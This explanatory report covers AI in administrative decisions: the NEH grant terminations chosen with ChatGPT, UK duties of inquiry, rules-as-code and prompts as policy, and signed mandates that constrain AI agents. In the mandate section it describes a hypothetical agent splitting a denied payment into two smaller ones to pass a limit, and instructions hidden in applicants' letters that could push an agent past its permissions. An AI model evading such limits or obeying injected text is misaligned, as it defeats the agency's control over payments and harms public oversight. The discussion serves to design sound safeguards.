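McMahon held that the terminations were ultra vires because DOGE staff had no statutory authority to select NEH grants for termination or direct anyone to end them. The plaintiffs were not suing under a statute that provides for this kind of challenge, and in such cases US courts step in only when an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. The judge found that this case went further, since Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants at all. An executive order could not supply that power, because a president cannot reassign a power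 that Congress gave to a particular official.

She decided the case without a trial. McDonald testified that he was the final decider, but she found that the documents contradicted him so clearly that his testimony did not create a genuine dispute. His only decision had been to let DOGE use his name, which she described as "a fig leaf".

On this reasoning, better signatures would not have made the terminations lawful. If McDonald had signed every notice himself with a private key that nobody else held, the log would have correctly shown that he signed, but DOGE staff would still have chosen the grants. A digital signature would have ruled out someone else typing his name, but the court's finding did not depend on who typed it.

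The judge also found two violations of the Constitution. The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because officials had singled out grants for views they associated with DEI and for the grants' connection with the Biden administration. The terminations also violated the guarantee of equal protection because officials had classified projects by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. For example, ChatGPT had labelled a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme for veterans in West Texas. These findings would stand even if McDonald had personally chosen every grant, and DOGE would still have lacked authority if its staff had used harmless criteria.

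The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because the officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own when it adopts them in its official actions.

She therefore did not find that a machine had decided. The officials labelled 1,057 grants as DEI, and they cancelled hundreds of others without that label because the Biden administration had awarded them. Two people with a goal but no legal power made the decisions, which would have been just as ultra vires if they had picked the grants by hand. This makes the case a limited guide to the heating agency, where the officer who confirms a refusal has the power to refuse. If that officer confirms without thinking, no one else can be identified as the person who really decided.

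The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from ending the same grants on the same grounds. She did not order it to pay the money, and recovering that might require a separate case in another court. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, because it came from a trial court, but they may find it persuasive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the Council appealed in August 2025 against an earlier order that had dismissed some of its claims, and the appeal court refused in September to expedite the case. That appeal is separate from any government challenge to the 2026 judgment.

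### Article 22C and the duty to inquire

UK law gives people more protection when no human was meaningfully involved in a decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the rules in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Since 5 February 2026, they have applied to significant decisions made solely by automated processing and based at least partly on personal data. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person affected about it, let them give their side, bring in a human if they ask for one, and give them a way to challenge the outcome.

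These safeguards do not cover a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. An agency therefore has an incentive to put an official at the end of an automated process. Because the involvement must be meaningful, a signature alone should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. But if the heating agency were in the UK and claimed that its officials were meaningfully involved, the household would have to challenge that claim, and the agency would hold nearly all the evidence.

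Huq argues that an older rule made by judges applies to decisions that officials take on AI advice. The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, in the north of England. The local council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives, which do not. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools and so had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister, who doubted that the council could finish selecting them in time, considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

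In the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

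Huq's argument extends this duty to AI and can be set out in five steps:

1. A public authority that uses a statutory power must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to inform itself before answering.
2. The authority remains legally responsible for the decision when AI only assists its official.
3. The reliability of a recommendation from a machine-learning system depends on the system's training data, design and testing. An official cannot judge these from the facts of one case.
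4. A decision is irrational if the authority lacked information that was central to it. When an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central.
5. An authority that relies heavily on AI must therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must go depends on the statute and on how much it relies on the system.

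An official deciding on the heating grant should ask whether the household is in severe hardship. If officials rely on the agent's answer, the agency should know how often the agent overlooks or misunderstands a disconnection letter.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge, because English courts give authorities wide discretion. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that the authority mainly decides what inquiries to make. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them. An agency that had read its supplier's accuracy figures and made no other inquiries might pass that test. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that the test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

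Huq replies that the existing legal test is adequate because what an authority needs to know depends on the circumstances. He cites a 2019 ruling that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. His reply is convincing for an agency that never tested its system, but weaker for one that tested badly, because the court would still defer to the agency's view of how much testing was enough.

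Officials rely on doctors and surveyors without investigating how they trained, but other bodies have already examined and licensed those professionals, and an official who doubts a medical report can phone the doctor. A new AI system may have had no comparable check unless the agency carried one out.

The Tameside duty falls on the authority, so an official with forty files does not have to assess a language model personally. The agency could test its AI agent before using it, test it again whenever the model changes, and give its officials the results. But an agency could do all of this and still employ officials who confirm every proposal without reading it. The duty concerns whether the authority knew enough, so it cannot by itself settle who decided.

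The NEH terminations illustrate the difference, although English law did not apply to them. They would probably fail both of Lord Diplock's questions. The statute does not make it relevant, after an award, whether a project relates "at all" to DEI, and nobody tried to find out what ChatGPT understood by DEI. But even if DOGE staff had asked the right question and researched every grant carefully, they would still have been the wrong people to decide.

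### Evidence that an official decided

McDonald expressed a view on some of the grants, but it changed nothing. A heating officer may have the power to change the outcome but no view of the case. An agency that wants to show that its officials really decide needs evidence that they had a view of the case and the power to change the outcome.

**The power to depart.** An auditor can start by checking whether the software's settings let the official reject a recommendation. In the Australian aged care system described earlier, the human assessors could not override the tool's result, so their involvement did not amount to a decision about funding. The restriction may also be informal. If confirming a recommended refusal takes one click but rejecting it takes a two-page memo and a manager's approval, the official formally has the power to depart from the recommendation, but the extra steps discourage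 its use. The best evidence of this power is a rejection that took effect. If managers reverse most rejections, the managers are deciding, and the auditor should check whether they have a delegation to do so.

McDonald received one-line rationales and did not know where they came from. If the heating officer's screen shows only the agent's conclusion that the papers do not establish severe hardship, the officer cannot notice that the agent ignored the disconnection letter. The agency should be able to show that the letter was available and that the officer opened it. Opening the letter does not prove that the officer read it, but an officer who never opened it did not weigh it. Having the officer record a provisional view before seeing the agent's proposal would also help, at least in cases that require judgement. This takes time, and saving time is often why the agency bought the agent.

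Comparing the number of decisions with the time available can show that individual review was impossible. DOGE's lists included about 1,477 grants for cancellation. At ten minutes each, McDonald would have needed about 246 hours, or six working weeks, to review them. Fox sent most of the notices only three weeks after McDonald first met with him and Cavanaugh, and McDonald received the final list just days before the notices went out. An officer who confirms 300 heating refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends an average of 90 seconds on each.

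The time recorded on a case can show that an officer didn't review it more reliably than it can show that they did. A file can stay open on a screen while the officer does something else, and some refusals take only seconds to review, such as one where the household's own payslip shows an income of 3,000. The auditor should therefore look separately at the cases that needed judgement, because an average across all cases can hide that an officer spent the same 15 seconds on a disconnection letter as on a payslip.

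The government could not give McMahon an example of Fox reviewing one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant. This may be a sign of neglect, though a high rate of agreement is not always one. Wolfson testified that NEH chairs had accepted the Council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. They had good reason to, since expert panels, NEH staff and the Council had already examined each application, and the chairs remained free to refuse.

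How often a careful official would disagree with the system depends on how often the system is wrong. If 5 percent of its proposed refusals are wrong, and the errors occur independently, the chance that 200 proposals contain none is 0.95^200, or less than one in 28,000. A careful official who would catch every error would therefore almost certainly reject at least one, and an official who confirmed all 200 was almost certainly missing errors. If only 1 percent are wrong, the chance of no errors in 200 is about 13 percent, so confirming them all is very little evidence that the official missed any.

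The agency therefore needs an estimate of the agent's error rate that doesn't come from the officers who confirm its proposals. It could have other officers decide a random sample of cases without seeing what the agent proposed. Suppose they disagree with the agent in 16 of 200 cases, while the confirming officers rejected only two of the same proposals. The confirming officers might defer to the agent too readily, or the agent might have found something that the other officers missed, so someone would have to read the disputed files.

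A target for how often officers depart from the machine's proposals would spoil the measure, because officers could meet it by rejecting proposals at random. An agency would learn more by checking whether they reject the right ones. It could add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, such as a refusal for a household whose supplier has already cut off its power, and count how many the officers catch. It would have to stop these refusals before any letters went out.

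**The official's own reasons.** Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales into his lists word for word, so they don't show his own reasoning. McDonald could not explain why a project on the records of Jewish community federations survived when others did not, and the judge treated such gaps as a sign that he had not exercised real authority over the list. An officer who did consider the disconnection letter should be able to say why it fell short of severe hardship. A reason written down at the time is better evidence than an explanation given a year later. But if the software offers to draft that reason, the auditor will need to know whether the officer changed the draft.

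## Turning a statute into operating policy

The heating statute does not define "severe hardship," so an officer deciding whether a disconnection letter qualifies needs a test from the agency. The agency's lawyers interpret the phrase, its managers write a test that staff can apply, and a programmer or prompt writer puts the test into the system, each adding something that the legislature did not write.

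A programmer can take "below 1,500" straight from the statute and write it as `income < 1500`, but someone still has to decide which month "last month" means, because the statute doesn't specify it. Suppose a household earned 1,430 in February and 1,900 in March, applies on 30 March and gets its answer on 4 April. It qualifies if "last month" means the month before the application, but not if it means the month before the decision.

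"Severe hardship" cannot be coded until someone makes a policy choice about what it means. The agency could require that the supplier has already cut the household off, accept a written threat to do so, or count anyone who spends more than a fifth of their income on heating. The household with the letter fails the first test and passes the second, and whether it passes the third depends on its bills. The first test narrows the statute's words, but the other two are defensible, so the agency's choice between them could decide this household's case.

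### Choices that programmers make without noticing

*Rules, Computation and Politics* describes a search for such choices in French housing benefit. The researchers could not see Cristal, the source code that calculates the benefit, so they rebuilt the calculation and met the ministry staff who write the housing law. They identified three types of "micro-choices" that had gone into the program unnoticed. Comparing the program's outputs with another program's might not have exposed these, since two programmers can make the same unexamined choice.

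People with legal training can also encode the same law differently. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites an experiment in which legally trained people encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act and produced different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Interpretation can have high stakes even when the rules are plain arithmetic. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the 2022 votes. The readings produced different sets of elected deputies, and one reproduced the official result.

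### A source for every rule

An agency can't avoid adding content when it turns a statute into operating policy, but it can mark what it added. The statute and section numbers in the table below are invented.

| Rule | What the system does | Source | What the agency added | Approved by the head of grants | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, version 1 | Checks that income last month was below 1,500 | Section 4(1)(a) | Nothing | 5 January | From 10 January |
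| 2, version 1 | Takes "last month" to mean the calendar month before the application | Section 4(1)(a) | The choice of month | 5 January | From 10 January |
| 3, version 2 | Finds severe hardship if the supplier has cut the household off or threatened in writing to do so | Section 4(1)(b) | The whole test | 10 March | From 11 March |
| 4, version 1 | Sends every other claim of severe hardship to an officer, who may accept other grounds | Section 4(1)(b) | The division of work | 5 January | From 10 January |
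| 5, version 1 | Pays 400 | Section 5 | Nothing | 5 January | From 10 January |

An auditor can check rules 1 and 5 by reading the statute. Rules 2, 3 and 4 need a reason as well as a citation, because a citation shows only which provision the agency consulted. A rule that counted only households already cut off could carry the same accurate citation to section 4(1)(b) as rule 3. Robodebt's averaging rule could have carried a citation to the income test it broke. The table should link each addition to a short note on why the agency thinks the statute permits it, with any legal advice attached.

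A rule often comes from more than one provision. The Dutch government runs an online portal where people check whether they need a permit for building work and other activities that affect the environment. The portal's decision models, which are tables of if-then rules, link to the articles of law they are based on. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) found 316 such references in 95 of these models, and the total rose to 343 after following the cross-references inside those articles. An agency that cites only one article may miss a definition or an exception in another. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) tries to prevent this by turning legal text into Python code that keeps the law's hierarchy and the references between its paragraphs.

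### Rules as code

"Rules as code" means writing legal rules in a form that a computer can run. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* calls such rules "machine consumable" and gives calculations and the eligibility criteria for a benefit as examples. The government proposed them because rule-making methods that predate digital services can lead an agency to implement something different from what policymakers intended.

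Rules are hard to trace in older systems. The fund that pays many French benefits, for example, runs about 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959. In code that old and large, one article of law may correspond to several rules in different places. Lawyers who check such a system often review test cases without seeing the code.

Another approach is to use Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. A programmer copies in an article of law and writes the code for it underneath, so a lawyer can compare the two. Catala also lets the programmer state a general rule and then its exceptions, as statutes do. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, tests it by encoding the whole French family benefits calculation. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the program is about 1,500 lines long, including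 the text of the law.

They then compared it with OpenFisca, an open-source simulator of taxes and benefits, and found that OpenFisca had left out a rule. Under article L755-12, the income cap does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. In a Catala file, an unencoded article appears as legal text with no code below it. A misread article is harder to spot because the code below it looks finished.

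Lawyers at the French tax administration write test cases for income tax. Bae reports that Mlang, an independently built version of the tax program, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. This is strong evidence that Mlang does what the administration's lawyers expect, but it doesn't show that a court would agree with them.

The Dutch tax administration uses RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that computers can process and lawyers can read, according to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025). *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a Dutch municipality whose welfare eligibility system, Avola, runs on encoded law that legal experts have validated. The municipality lists Avola in a public register with 17 other systems in use, so residents can at least learn that it exists.

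The Dutch planning models are well made, but Graus found that about half of their steps passed their input on unchanged. Those steps reflect a naming convention and don't affect the result, but a lawyer who checks the model against the statute still has to read them.

*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that formal code removes ambiguity and allows mathematical proof that a program matches its specification, but that most citizens cannot understand it. Parliament could enact the code itself, which would leave no gap between statute and program. New Zealand legal researchers oppose this because they think it would undermine the courts' role and give the executive too much power, according to Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*. Their objection applies to the heating grant. If parliament had enacted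 rule 3 as code, a judge would have much less room to ask what "severe hardship" means for a household with no electricity supplier.

### When the law changes in the middle of a month

Suppose parliament raises the heating grant's income limit from 1,500 to 1,600 on 16 April. A household with a March income of 1,550 applied on 10 April, and the agency decides the case on 20 April. The household gets nothing if the new limit covers applications made from 16 April, but gets 400 if it covers decisions made from that date. The new limit might instead cover only income from months that begin after the change, in which case even a household that applies on 5 May with an April income of 1,550 would not qualify.

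Amending statutes often include a transitional provision, which states which cases the old law still governs. If this one doesn't, the agency has to choose a reading and record it as its own addition. Suppose the provision keeps the old law for applications made before 16 April. Rule 1 then needs a version 2, with the limit of 1,600, for applications made from that date, while version 1 stays in the table for earlier ones. If the agency overwrote version 1, it could no longer decide the household's appeal correctly.

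The table also needs the date the software changed, which may differ from the date in the law. If the agency installed version 2 on 20 April, it applied the wrong limit for four days. With both dates on file, it can find and reopen applications made on or after 16 April, with incomes from 1,500 up to 1,600, that it refused under version 1.

Bae measured how much such clauses matter, using the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized. Those firms get tax and other benefits, and listed companies state their status in every annual report. Korea replaced its size tests in 2015, but a transitional clause let firms that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote a program to apply the rules and compared its results with 10,901 annual disclosures. For the financial years 2015 to 2017, the results matched 83 to 86 percent of the disclosures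 without the transitional clause and a related rule, and 89 to 90 percent with them. Applying the 2025 revenue limits to every year changed only 3.5 percent of the size decisions.

The clause also raised an unsettled legal question. A firm that outgrows the limits normally keeps its status for three more years, but it is unclear whether the clause allows those years to firms it had protected. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on this. The two readings gave different results for 189 disclosures, 130 of which fitted the stricter reading. An agency has to choose one reading to encode such a clause in a program, and so takes a position on an open question. Unless the rule table marks the rule as contested, officials will probably treat it as settled.

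### Language models that write the rules

Encoding a statute by hand is slow, and several researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models had to turn US tax statutes and the facts of a case into a logic program. All the larger models solved at least 10 percent of the cases, and performance rose sharply with model size.

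Graus had GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, write decision models from Dutch planning law. Even when the prompt listed the exact inputs and outputs, the generated models matched the ones the government uses on only 51 to 53 percent of test scenarios. One generated model, on wind turbine noise, had nearly the same structure as the government's version but gave the same answer only 30 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 is several generations old, so newer language models may well do better.

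Bae ran a newer test in November 2026. Four models each wrote programs for the Korean rules, and the table gives the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Legal text that the model received | Agreement with Bae's own program | Agreement with what firms disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of main provisions, correct for the date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Only the current law | 94.5% | 86.3% |
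| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The model's scores against the firms' disclosures, in the second column, are about ten points lower than its high scores in the first. Bae's own program did no better against the disclosures, at 89.1 percent. The model had largely reproduced one person's reading of the law, including the places where that reading departs from practice. The true score is uncertain because the disclosures are the firms' own assessments and some will be wrong. An agency that grades a generated rule against its own lawyers' answers will also have trouble seeing its lawyers' mistakes.

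The high score without any legal text is not very impressive, because only about 12 percent of the cases lay within 20 percent of a revenue limit and a rough rule classifies most firms correctly. But a missing clause can matter a great deal for the firms it covers. Among firms that the transitional clause covered in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched 93.5 percent of disclosures when the model had the clause and 34.8 percent when it did not.

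For the early years, one generated program gave the right answers on the wrong legal basis. It was based only on the current law, so it preserved the protected firms' status through the ordinary three-year extension instead of the transitional clause. The two rules gave the same results until the 2017 reports, then diverged. The program would have passed a test limited to those early years, but a lawyer who checked the source of each rule would have caught the error.

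Models also have trouble telling which version of a law applies. Bae cites one study in which models merged an amendment into a German statute correctly only half the time, and another in which nine models strongly favoured the newer law when reading Chinese civil judgments. The heating agency could reasonably let a model draft version 2 of rule 1, but a lawyer should still write down which applications that version covers.

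### Prompts as policy

An agency that uses a language model can describe the test in a prompt instead of writing code. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) calls prompts a "configurable policy layer" and warns that templates often pass between teams, contractors and vendors without formal policy review. Fox's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants was a prompt of this kind.

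If someone added the sentence "Protect public money and propose refusal where the evidence is weak" to the heating agent's prompt, it would raise the standard of proof for every household, even though it sounds like ordinary caution. No provision of the statute supports that change. If the agency had to attach each sentence of its prompt to a row in the rule table, it would find no row for this one. An administrative court could also object to the sentence on familiar grounds. As Cobbe and colleagues note, the duty to consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant applies to the factors that a system's designer selects.

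Few governments have rules yet on system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any case. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) searched for policy documents that deal explicitly with them and found eight. Among these is UK guidance that tells projects to document their system prompts along with their models and data. Internal documentation does not inform the public, but freedom-of-information law may give people access to it. New Zealand's law gives people a right to see the internal rules and guidelines that an agency uses to make decisions about them, which probably include a prompt that defines severe hardship.

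Publishing the prompt still doesn't settle how a model will interpret it. The code `income < 1500` gives the same result on any computer, but where a prompt is vague, different models may fill the gaps differently. Bae gave four models the same 343 prompts and found no way of supplying the legal text that was better for all four. Graus kept the model constant and changed only the worked example in the prompt. For a third of the planning rules tested, at least one of five attempts matched the government's model perfectly, but the average across attempts was barely above half.

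When a supplier updates its model, the agency's policy can change even if its wording stays the same. The agency can check by running the old and new models on the same set of past applications. If they disagree on 12 of 400 hardship cases, officials should read those 12 before using the new model on live cases. They should also run the old model twice, since some of the 12 disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a doctrine that specifies when updating a system amounts to amending the rule.

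Giving the model less to decide also limits the problem. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a health service that identifies symptoms in patients' messages and applies written clinical rules to them. Its developers had enough data to train the policy into a model, but kept the rules separate so that the medical team could read and edit them. This made errors easier to find. In one missed emergency, the system had identified the right symptom, but the relevant rules covered only patients enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies. The service went live in June 2026, and clinicians have since added 48 rules themselves. The rules were readable but not always good, and nurses marked 17.8 percent of flagged cases as unnecessary.

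The heating agent could work the same way. The model would read the letter and report that it comes from an electricity supplier and threatens disconnection. Rule 3, written as ordinary code, would then classify the case as severe hardship. The model could still misread the letter, but it could no longer change what severe hardship means.

### Learned rules that wait for a signature

When a system derives rules from past cases, it can be unclear when a rule becomes the agency's own. In Dedalo, an Italian system for sorting documents, a rule proposed by the software takes effect only after an office adopts it through a formal administrative act. Each rule therefore has an adoption date and someone accountable for it.

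This goes further than common Italian practice. According to Galetta and Pinotti (2023), Italy has no general rules on automated administrative decisions, and when an authority has its own rules that mention automation, they are most often in an internal guideline or circular. The courts have filled part of the gap. *AI Act e pubblica amministrazione* describes a 2019 judgment in which the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that algorithms have clear advantages but held that automated decisions must still follow the principles that govern all administrative action.

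For the heating grant, a learning system might detect that officers nearly always accept letters that give a disconnection date and reject those that don't, and draft a rule to match. Under Dedalo's procedure, the draft would not affect households until the head of grants had adopted it, ideally after checking whether the officers' habit was lawful. The procedure works only if a person can read the learned rule. A formal act adopting a few billion model weights would be dated and signed, but the person who signed it would have little idea what they had approved.

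### Fixed rules and individual cases

The more exact the agency makes its rules, the more it risks unlawfully fettering its discretion. For example, a household that heats with oil and has an empty tank will never have the letter that rule 3 requires, because no supplier can cut it off, but it may be colder than a household that has the letter.

The leading English case also concerned a grant with a fixed threshold. A ministry had the power to help firms pay for new equipment and, as a matter of policy, refused to subsidise any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with a great many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry had listened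 to British Oxygen first.

A program can't listen in that sense unless somebody has given it a way to pass the case on. Rule 4 provides one by sending every other claim of hardship to an officer. Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications divides the work similarly. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) reports that, according to the government's published assessment, the system automates only favourable findings on eligibility and refuses nobody. The officers who handle the other applications do not see the system's rules or analysis, a restriction meant to keep their judgement independent.

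Routing answers much of the objection, but it has weak points. If the heating agent picks out the exceptional cases, a household whose case it fails to recognise never reaches an officer. Sending officers every case that the rules do not clearly approve, as Canada does, is safer but gives them more work. The officer must also be free to depart from rule 3, because an officer whose manual repeats the rule and allows no other grounds is as fettered as the program. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) cites an assessment of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal by the Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law, which stressed rigid enforcement, weak safeguards and limited remedies. The benefits system had officials at many points, but their presence did not prevent systematic error.

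Fixed rules have some advantages. Two officers with full discretion may treat the same oil tank differently, and a household can't argue with a standard that exists only in an officer's head. Bae gives a German example of how much an open standard can shift in practice. Hospitals there may perform certain procedures only if they expect to do enough of them, and insurers can contest that expectation if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34 to 64 percent. No threshold in code could have reproduced those decisions. A sensible agency will therefore write rules for the common cases, leave the rest to officials, and periodically read their decisions to see whether a new rule has emerged.

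### When a formula needs public notice

An agency that replaces discretion with a formula may also have to tell the public first. US administrative law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before the rule becomes binding, except for policy statements and rules that only interpret a statute. In Arkansas, an agency adopted an algorithm that was subject to this kind of requirement without meeting it.

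Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided at their discretion how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire. The people who sued lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, according to the summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), in which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, said most recipients' care fell from about eight hours a day to five, as reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

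On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting the rules that allowed the formula. He barred the department from using the formula until it adopted them properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department proposed an emergency rule instead, and that a legislative committee approved it the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance" of his order. The state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, because the emergency rule had brought the department into compliance.

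The ruling was a modest victory for the recipients because it concerned how the department had adopted the formula, and within days the department could lawfully use the same formula again. Legal Aid argued that nurses could have gone back to setting the hours in the meantime. Agencies that automate decisions would benefit from keeping such a fallback, since a court may order them to stop using a system at short notice.

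The notice requirement also applies to each later change. In late 2025 the Arkansas Department of Human Services proposed revisions to the manual for its current assessment system and gave the public 30 days to comment, with a planned start date of 1 April 2026. Anyone can look up the notice to find out which version applied to a decision that month.

It is less clear how this would work for a prompt. If the heating agency were in Arkansas and put rule 3 into its agent's instructions, a court could well treat those instructions as a rule, since they determine who gets paid as firmly as the care formula did. But an agency may edit a prompt every week, and most edits fix a typo or change the layout of a reply. Requiring thirty days' notice for every edit would be absurd, yet without any notice requirement the agency could rewrite its hardship test in private. The agency could roughly sort edits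 by running the comparison on past applications. An edit that changes no outcomes can go ahead with a version number and a named approver, and one that turns payments into refusals should wait for public comment.

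## Signed mandates that limit what an AI agent may do

The heating agent uses the rule table to determine which households qualify, but the table doesn't stop the agent from ordering a payment of 4,000. In many systems, the only safeguard against that is code that a developer wrote when connecting the agent to the payment system. An auditor who wants to know what the agent had permission to do in March has to find and read the March version of that code. The head of grants never signed the code, and can't withdraw the agent's permission without asking a developer to change the code.

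*Mandato* describes two further weaknesses. The same code checks whether an action is allowed and then carries it out, so a bug, or a malicious instruction hidden in an applicant's letter, can get the agent past its limits. Ordinary logs also make poor evidence in a dispute, because staff can edit them and nobody signs them. The design therefore moves the permission into a mandate, a separate file that the head of grants signs. A lawyer can read the mandate, and the agency can revoke it without changing the agent.

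### What a mandate contains

A mandate has eight fields: an identifier, the principal who gives the permission, the agent that receives it, the scope, the conditions, the period of validity, the rules on sub-mandates, and the principal's digital signature over the other fields. The agent field specifies a key, a deployment and a model version. A mandate for one version therefore shouldn't cover the next, although a supplier could change the model without changing the version name.

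The scope is a list of permissions, which *Mandato* calls grants. Each permission names a tool, which is a function the agent can call, such as ordering a payment. It can limit the values the agent enters and set a quota, such as a total amount. It also has an oversight class, which determines whether a call within the limits runs automatically, waits for a person to confirm it, or never runs.

The limits must use a small, fixed set of conditions: equal values, lists of allowed values, numeric ranges, the opening characters of an identifier, and the presence or absence of a field. This keeps the check fast and lets an auditor follow it line by line. These conditions can't express "severe hardship", so that test has to stay in the operating policy.

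The head of grants could sign this mandate:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Mandate 7 |
| Principal | The head of grants, identified by an official certificate |
| Agent | The heating agent's key, deployment and model version |
| Permission 1 | Read application files: automatic |
| Permission 2 | Pay a grant: automatic, up to 400 per payment and 40,000 per day, on application numbers that begin with HG |
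| Permission 3 | Refuse an application: an official must confirm, and the call must include a reason |
| Permission 4 | Cancel a grant: forbidden |
| Conditions | Between 07:00 and 19:00, for heating grant decisions only |
| Validity | 1 April to 30 June |
| Sub-mandates | One level, for reading files only |
| Signature | Made with the head of grants' private key |

The system permits a call if an automatic permission covers it, escalates the call to a person if a permission that needs confirmation covers it, and denies everything else. A permission covers a call only if the signatures are valid, the time and conditions fit, the tool matches, the values lie within the limits and some of the quota remains. This "deny by default" approach blocks calls that rely on an expired mandate or an unknown tool without anyone having to write a rule against them.

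### Three calls by the heating agent

On 14 April the agent requests a payment of 400 on application HG-2041. Permission 2 covers the request, so the system permits it and raises the day's total from 12,000 to 12,400.

The agent then asks to refuse HG-2057, which came from the household with an income of 1,430 and the disconnection letter. Permission 3 covers this call but requires confirmation. The system holds the call and shows it to an official, along with the mandate clause that triggered the escalation.

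The third call is for a payment of 800 on HG-2063, because the applicant asked for help with two cold months and the agent added the two amounts together. No permission covers 800, so the system denies the call and logs it. The application is still open, but unless the agency has a routine for picking up such cases, nobody will work on it while the household waits for an answer.

After the denial, the agent might try two payments of 400 instead. Each is within the limit, so both would go through, and the quota would not stop such payments until the day's total reached 40,000. *Mandato* is not meant to prevent misuse that satisfies every condition. The agency would need another safeguard, such as a payment system that rejects a second payment on the same application.

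Whoever drafts the mandate must also avoid overlapping permissions. Suppose the agency adds a permission that requires confirmation for payments above 300, but leaves permission 2 as it is. Both now cover a payment of 350. The published rule tests for an automatic permission first, so the payment would go out unconfirmed. To prevent this, the drafter would also have to lower the limit in permission 2 to 300.

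### Separate components decide and enforce

*Mandato* runs as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the payment system, and the real payment system accepts connections only from the proxy. One component intercepts each call and waits while a second component checks it against the mandate, the list of revocations and the running totals. If the second component fails, the first blocks the call.

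Neither component uses a language model. The same call under the same mandate, with the same totals and revocations, always produces the same result, so an auditor can repeat the check months later. If a model made the check, a persuasive sentence in an applicant's letter might change the result, and the same check might produce a different result the next day. Similar designs also keep models out of the decision. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) denies the call if the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policy and the keys on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials to read or change them.

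The signed mandate also records who decided that payments may run unattended, a choice that developers otherwise tend to make. For refusals, the record should show which refusal the official approved. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a human approver signs the mandate with a passkey, a type of key people already use to log in to websites. Each later action carries a mark showing whether the agent is acting within its mandate or a person approved that specific action. If a person approved it, the mark comes with their signature on that action, so nobody can reuse an official's approval of one refusal for another.

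### Sub-mandates may only narrow

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent. The heating agent might have a second agent read letters, and that second agent should not gain the power to pay. *Mandato* accepts a sub-mandate only if its permissions fall within those of the parent mandate, its conditions are at least as strict and it expires no later. An action that needs confirmation under the parent mandate cannot become automatic under the sub-mandate. The system checks the whole chain, and if one mandate is invalid, so is every sub-mandate below it.

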